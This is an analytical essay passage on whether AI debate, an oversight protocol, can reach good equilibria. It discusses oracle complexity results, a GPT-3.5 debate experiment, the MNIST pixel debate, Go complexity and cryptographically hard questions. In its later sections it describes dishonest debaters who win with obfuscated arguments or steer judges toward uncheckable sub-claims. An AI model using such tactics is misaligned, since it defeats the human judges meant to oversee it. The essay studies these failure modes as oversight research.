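A designer could build a judge with the right form. One model could reduce each statement to 1,000 numbers without seeing the other side's statement, and a fixed formula could compute the verdict from products of one number from each side. But finding a best response would then mean searching the inputs of a large neural network for the text whose 1,000 numbers score highest against given weights. This kind of search can be hard even when a single number summarises a strategy. In the earlier game where the row player chose between "always 0" and "always 1", the payoff depended only on how often the column player's input made the circuit C output 1, but solving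 the game was still NP-complete.

Language models used as judges normally read both statements together, so they can check whether a reply answers the other side's point. There is no obvious reason for their verdicts to reduce to a short list of marginals.

### When best responses are free

Even when the payoffs have no helpful structure, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium faster if it has an oracle for best responses. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study zero-sum games with N strategies per player and an oracle that takes any list of the opponent's strategies, with their probabilities, and returns a best response in one step. They show that the oracle reduces the number of steps needed from about N to about √N. No algorithm using the oracle can improve on √N by more than logarithmic factors, even if it only has to find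 the game's value to within 1/4 and may fail a third of the time.

Taking a square root doesn't help much when N is exponential. For 100-bit strategies, √N is 2^50, or about 10^15. For 1,000-bit strategies, it is about 3 × 10^150.

Their proof uses a game based on hill climbing. Each string of d bits has a height, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Exactly one string, the peak, has no higher neighbour. Each player picks a string. The row player pays 1 if the column player's string is strictly higher and 0 otherwise, except that if both pick the peak, the payment is 1/4 if the peak's height is even and 3/4 if it is odd. Both players do best to pick the peak, so estimating the game's value to within less than 1/4 reveals whether the peak's height is even or odd. Aldous and later Aaronson proved that, in the worst case, finding this out requires looking up about 2^(d/2)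 heights.

The best-response oracle hardly helps. Suppose the opponent's list doesn't contain the peak. The highest string on the list has a higher neighbour, and that neighbour beats everything on the list, so it is a best response. The oracle can therefore answer every such query with a string one step uphill from the highest one it was given, and the path to the peak may be exponentially long.

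Training that followed this pattern would look like steady progress in tests against old checkpoints, because each new player would beat every earlier version every time. But after a billion rounds, the latest player could still lose every game to one that picked the peak. Even perfect best responses at each step therefore don't guarantee that self-play approaches equilibrium in a reasonable time.

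The algorithm that matches the bound combines random sampling with hill climbing. A player choosing among 20-bit strings has about a million strategies. If the player samples 1,024 of them at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is among the 1,024 highest, and from there the peak is at most 1,023 uphill steps away. Hazan and Koren extend this idea to arbitrary games by running several versions of multiplicative weights on a small set of strategies.

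These results are consistent with the earlier theorem that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can find approximately optimal strategies for any circuit game in polynomial time, because an NP oracle can answer many more kinds of question. In the hill game, one could find the peak's height by binary search, asking the oracle whether any string is higher than 500, then 750, and so on.

### Adding noise to the best response

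The hill game also depends on how the oracle breaks ties. The next string uphill is a best response, but so are the peak and every string in between. If the oracle chose among them at random, each answer would on average halve the number of strings still higher up. In a game with 2^100 strings, about 70 answers would reach the peak.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume an oracle with this kind of randomness. Their "smooth" oracle adds a random amount to the total payoff of each of the N strategies and returns the strategy with the highest result. They use Kalai and Vempala's theorem that a player who calls this oracle once per round and plays the strategy it returns has an expected total regret of order √(T ln N) after T rounds. With 1,000-bit statements, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, ignoring the constant.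 When both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues' own theorem is more useful for games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. It concerns internal regret, which is how much a player could have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time they played it. If all players keep their internal regret low, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In a very large game, low internal regret is a weak requirement by itself, because someone who plays uniformly at random almost never uses any particular action and so has little to gain from replacing it. The theorem therefore bounds both kinds of regret at once, again at order √(T ln N). The algorithm calls the oracle about T log T times per round, and its remaining computation is polynomial in T. Earlier methods took time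 at least proportional to N.

All of this assumes that each call to the oracle takes one unit of time. For 1,000-bit statements, an oracle that followed the definition literally would have to add noise to 2^1000 payoffs and search them all. The theorem shows that the remaining work is small if someone can do this search. It doesn't show how to do the search or that a language model does it.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a special case in which a few relevant sentences earn a high reward and all the others earn almost nothing. They compare this case to debate, but a relevant sentence earns its reward whatever the opponent says, so the model leaves out refutation, which the original argument for debate relies on.

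Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in practice. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters saw the passage. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave each answer a probability. In the control condition, every model always chose its most probable next token. The other three conditions added random noise (with a standard deviation of 0.2) to the probabilities shown to each debater, had the debaters sample their words, or did both.

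The judge picked the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, but only the combination made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The judge also failed to answer less often in that condition (p = 0.035), so part of the improvement may have come from more verdicts rather than better arguments. A standard correction for comparing three conditions to one control would require p to be below about 0.017, so the evidence that noise helps is weak. The experiment also differs from the theorem's setting. Chen and colleagues changed one number that a debater sees, while the theorem adds noise to the payoff of every statement the debater could make. They also measured the judge's accuracy, not the debaters' regret.

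### What worst-case hardness predicts

Finding good strategies is hard even when best responses are supplied, but trained models may still play large games well. Under assumptions such as P ≠ PSPACE, the hardness theorems rule out only a feasible method that is right on every question of every length. A model could be right on almost all the questions people ask without contradicting any of these theorems.

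The theorems also don't usually establish how long an input must be before the problem becomes intractable. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer provided a rare exception for a language of logical statements about the natural numbers. As Fortnow recounts, they proved that any circuit that decides which statements of up to 616 characters are true needs more than 10^123 gates. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would more than fill the known universe as astronomers then estimated it. Even this bound doesn't identify which statements a smaller circuit would get wrong, or how many. The theorems about debate give no comparable figures for questions of a particular length.

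In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit. The experiment shows that a particular game can be easy to play well despite its size. There are about 2.3 × 10^17 ways to choose six of an image's 784 pixels in order. The debaters could only reveal pixels that weren't blank, so the real number was smaller, about 10^13 if an image had 150 such pixels.

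The debaters needed no training. For each move, Monte Carlo tree search tried 10,000 continuations, concentrating on the more promising ones, and used the judge network to score the final set of pixels each time. That is 60,000 continuations per game, or about one in 170 million of the possible orders. Irving and colleagues ran separate games for all nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They averaged over three runs for each lie so that the liar wouldn't benefit from choosing the luckiest of nine noisy searches.

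| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can change its claim | Honest wins when the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The well-known gap between 59.4 and 88.9 per cent has two causes. In the middle column, the honest side wins only if the judge ranks the true digit above all nine others, which is the same test used to score answers on random pixels. Choosing the pixels through debate therefore adds 15 percentage points in the six-pixel game, and making the liar commit to one digit adds another 14.5.

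Search doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Irving and colleagues attribute the most common successful lies to the rule against revealing blank pixels, because an honest debater could otherwise disprove a claimed 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The game is also small enough to solve exactly. The judge ignores the order of the pixels, so an image with 150 usable pixels has only about 14 billion possible final sets, and a computer could score them all and work backwards. The experiment is good evidence that one can find strong play when the judge is simple and fixed, but it can't show how the difficulty grows with longer debates.

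### Strong players on boards nobody can solve

Chess and Go are better evidence, because theorists have studied how their difficulty grows. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, deciding who wins from a given position is EXP-complete for chess on an n × n board, if the number of pieces grows with the board. The same is true of Go under Japanese rules. So no polynomial-time algorithm can play these games perfectly on boards of every size, whether or not P = NP. Yet programs trained by self-play beat the best human players on the standard boards. Irving and colleagues find this encouraging because they regard Go as a debate about the best move, judged by the rules of the game.

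Beating people at Go is much easier than finding the value of the game. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) report exact values for boards with up to 30 points, while the standard board has 361. Their program solves the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six processor threads, compared with more than five hours for the previous best program. They also found that an exact solution can depend on a small detail of the rules. On the 4 × 7 board, Black wins by 28 points if the rules only restrict immediate recaptures, but by 12 if they forbid repeating any earlier position. The published line of best play fails partway through under the second rule. Nobody knows how far the strongest programs are from perfect play on the full board. Timbers and colleagues found that trained adversaries could exploit an AlphaZero agent.

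The hard positions in the proofs are also unlike those in real games. The EXP-completeness proof for Go relies on carefully arranged kos, patterns in which the players could recapture the same stones forever if the rules allowed it. The checkers proof concerns arbitrary positions, and the survey lists the outcome from a natural starting position on an n × n board as an open problem. Irving and colleagues note that professional Go games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but that John Tromp and Gunnar Farnebäck constructed legal games lasting more than 10^47 moves.

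Whether strong play in Go is a good precedent for debate depends partly on who can create hard positions. A Go player can only place stones, and the opponent can usually avoid or break up a strange arrangement, but a debater writing in ordinary language can introduce any mathematical problem that fits within the word limit.

### Questions that are hard on purpose

Most hard problems have many easy instances, but cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every instance, such as factoring the product of two large random primes. We have good reason to expect trained models to fail on questions that contain such a problem.

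Suppose two debaters are asked whether a program could ever delete its user's files, and the program does this only if someone enters a prime factor of RSA-2048 smaller than some number X. The program can be read in a minute, but answering the question for every X would amount to factoring RSA-2048, so the debate is only as good as the debaters' ability to factor. The program's author could have written this condition easily and, by using a number whose factors they had kept instead of RSA-2048, could have been able to trigger the deletion at any time.

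Few everyday questions are like this. Choosing between Alaska and Bali doesn't require factoring, and a trainer could reasonably hope that debates about travel, medicine or ordinary software never involve a cryptographic problem. For a fixed set of such questions, the trainer could also measure how often the debaters go wrong, at least where the answers are known.

The objection to this is that the debaters help choose the questions. Alice may be asked an easy question and defend a false answer with sub-claims that neither side can check, as in an obfuscated argument. Average performance on the questions people ask is then weak evidence about performance on the sub-claims she picks.

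In theory, too, good results on a random sample of questions need not carry over to a contest in which an opponent chooses the questions. Hazan and Koren cite a 1990 proof by Avrim Blum that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some rules are easy to learn from random examples but infeasible to learn when an adversary chooses the sequence. Similarly, a debater who found one of Lipton and Young's anti-checkers would have a list of questions on which any much smaller opponent makes many mistakes. But Alice can use only the hard questions that she can construct, so the obvious danger is cryptographic problems, which are easy to make.

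A judge could respond by rewarding a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that claim, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to resolve, for example, the debaters can play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. This works when the difficulty is the length of the argument, because Bob can disprove Alice's claim by winning within the limit. It is less clear how Alice could show that a short question is computationally hard, since nobody has proved even that factoring is hard. A judge who accepts such claims too readily makes the debate useless, because the best strategy is then to say that nothing can be known.

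If a protocol accepts only arguments with low sensitivity, a false conclusion can't rest on one false sub-claim hidden among many, so steering loses much of its benefit.
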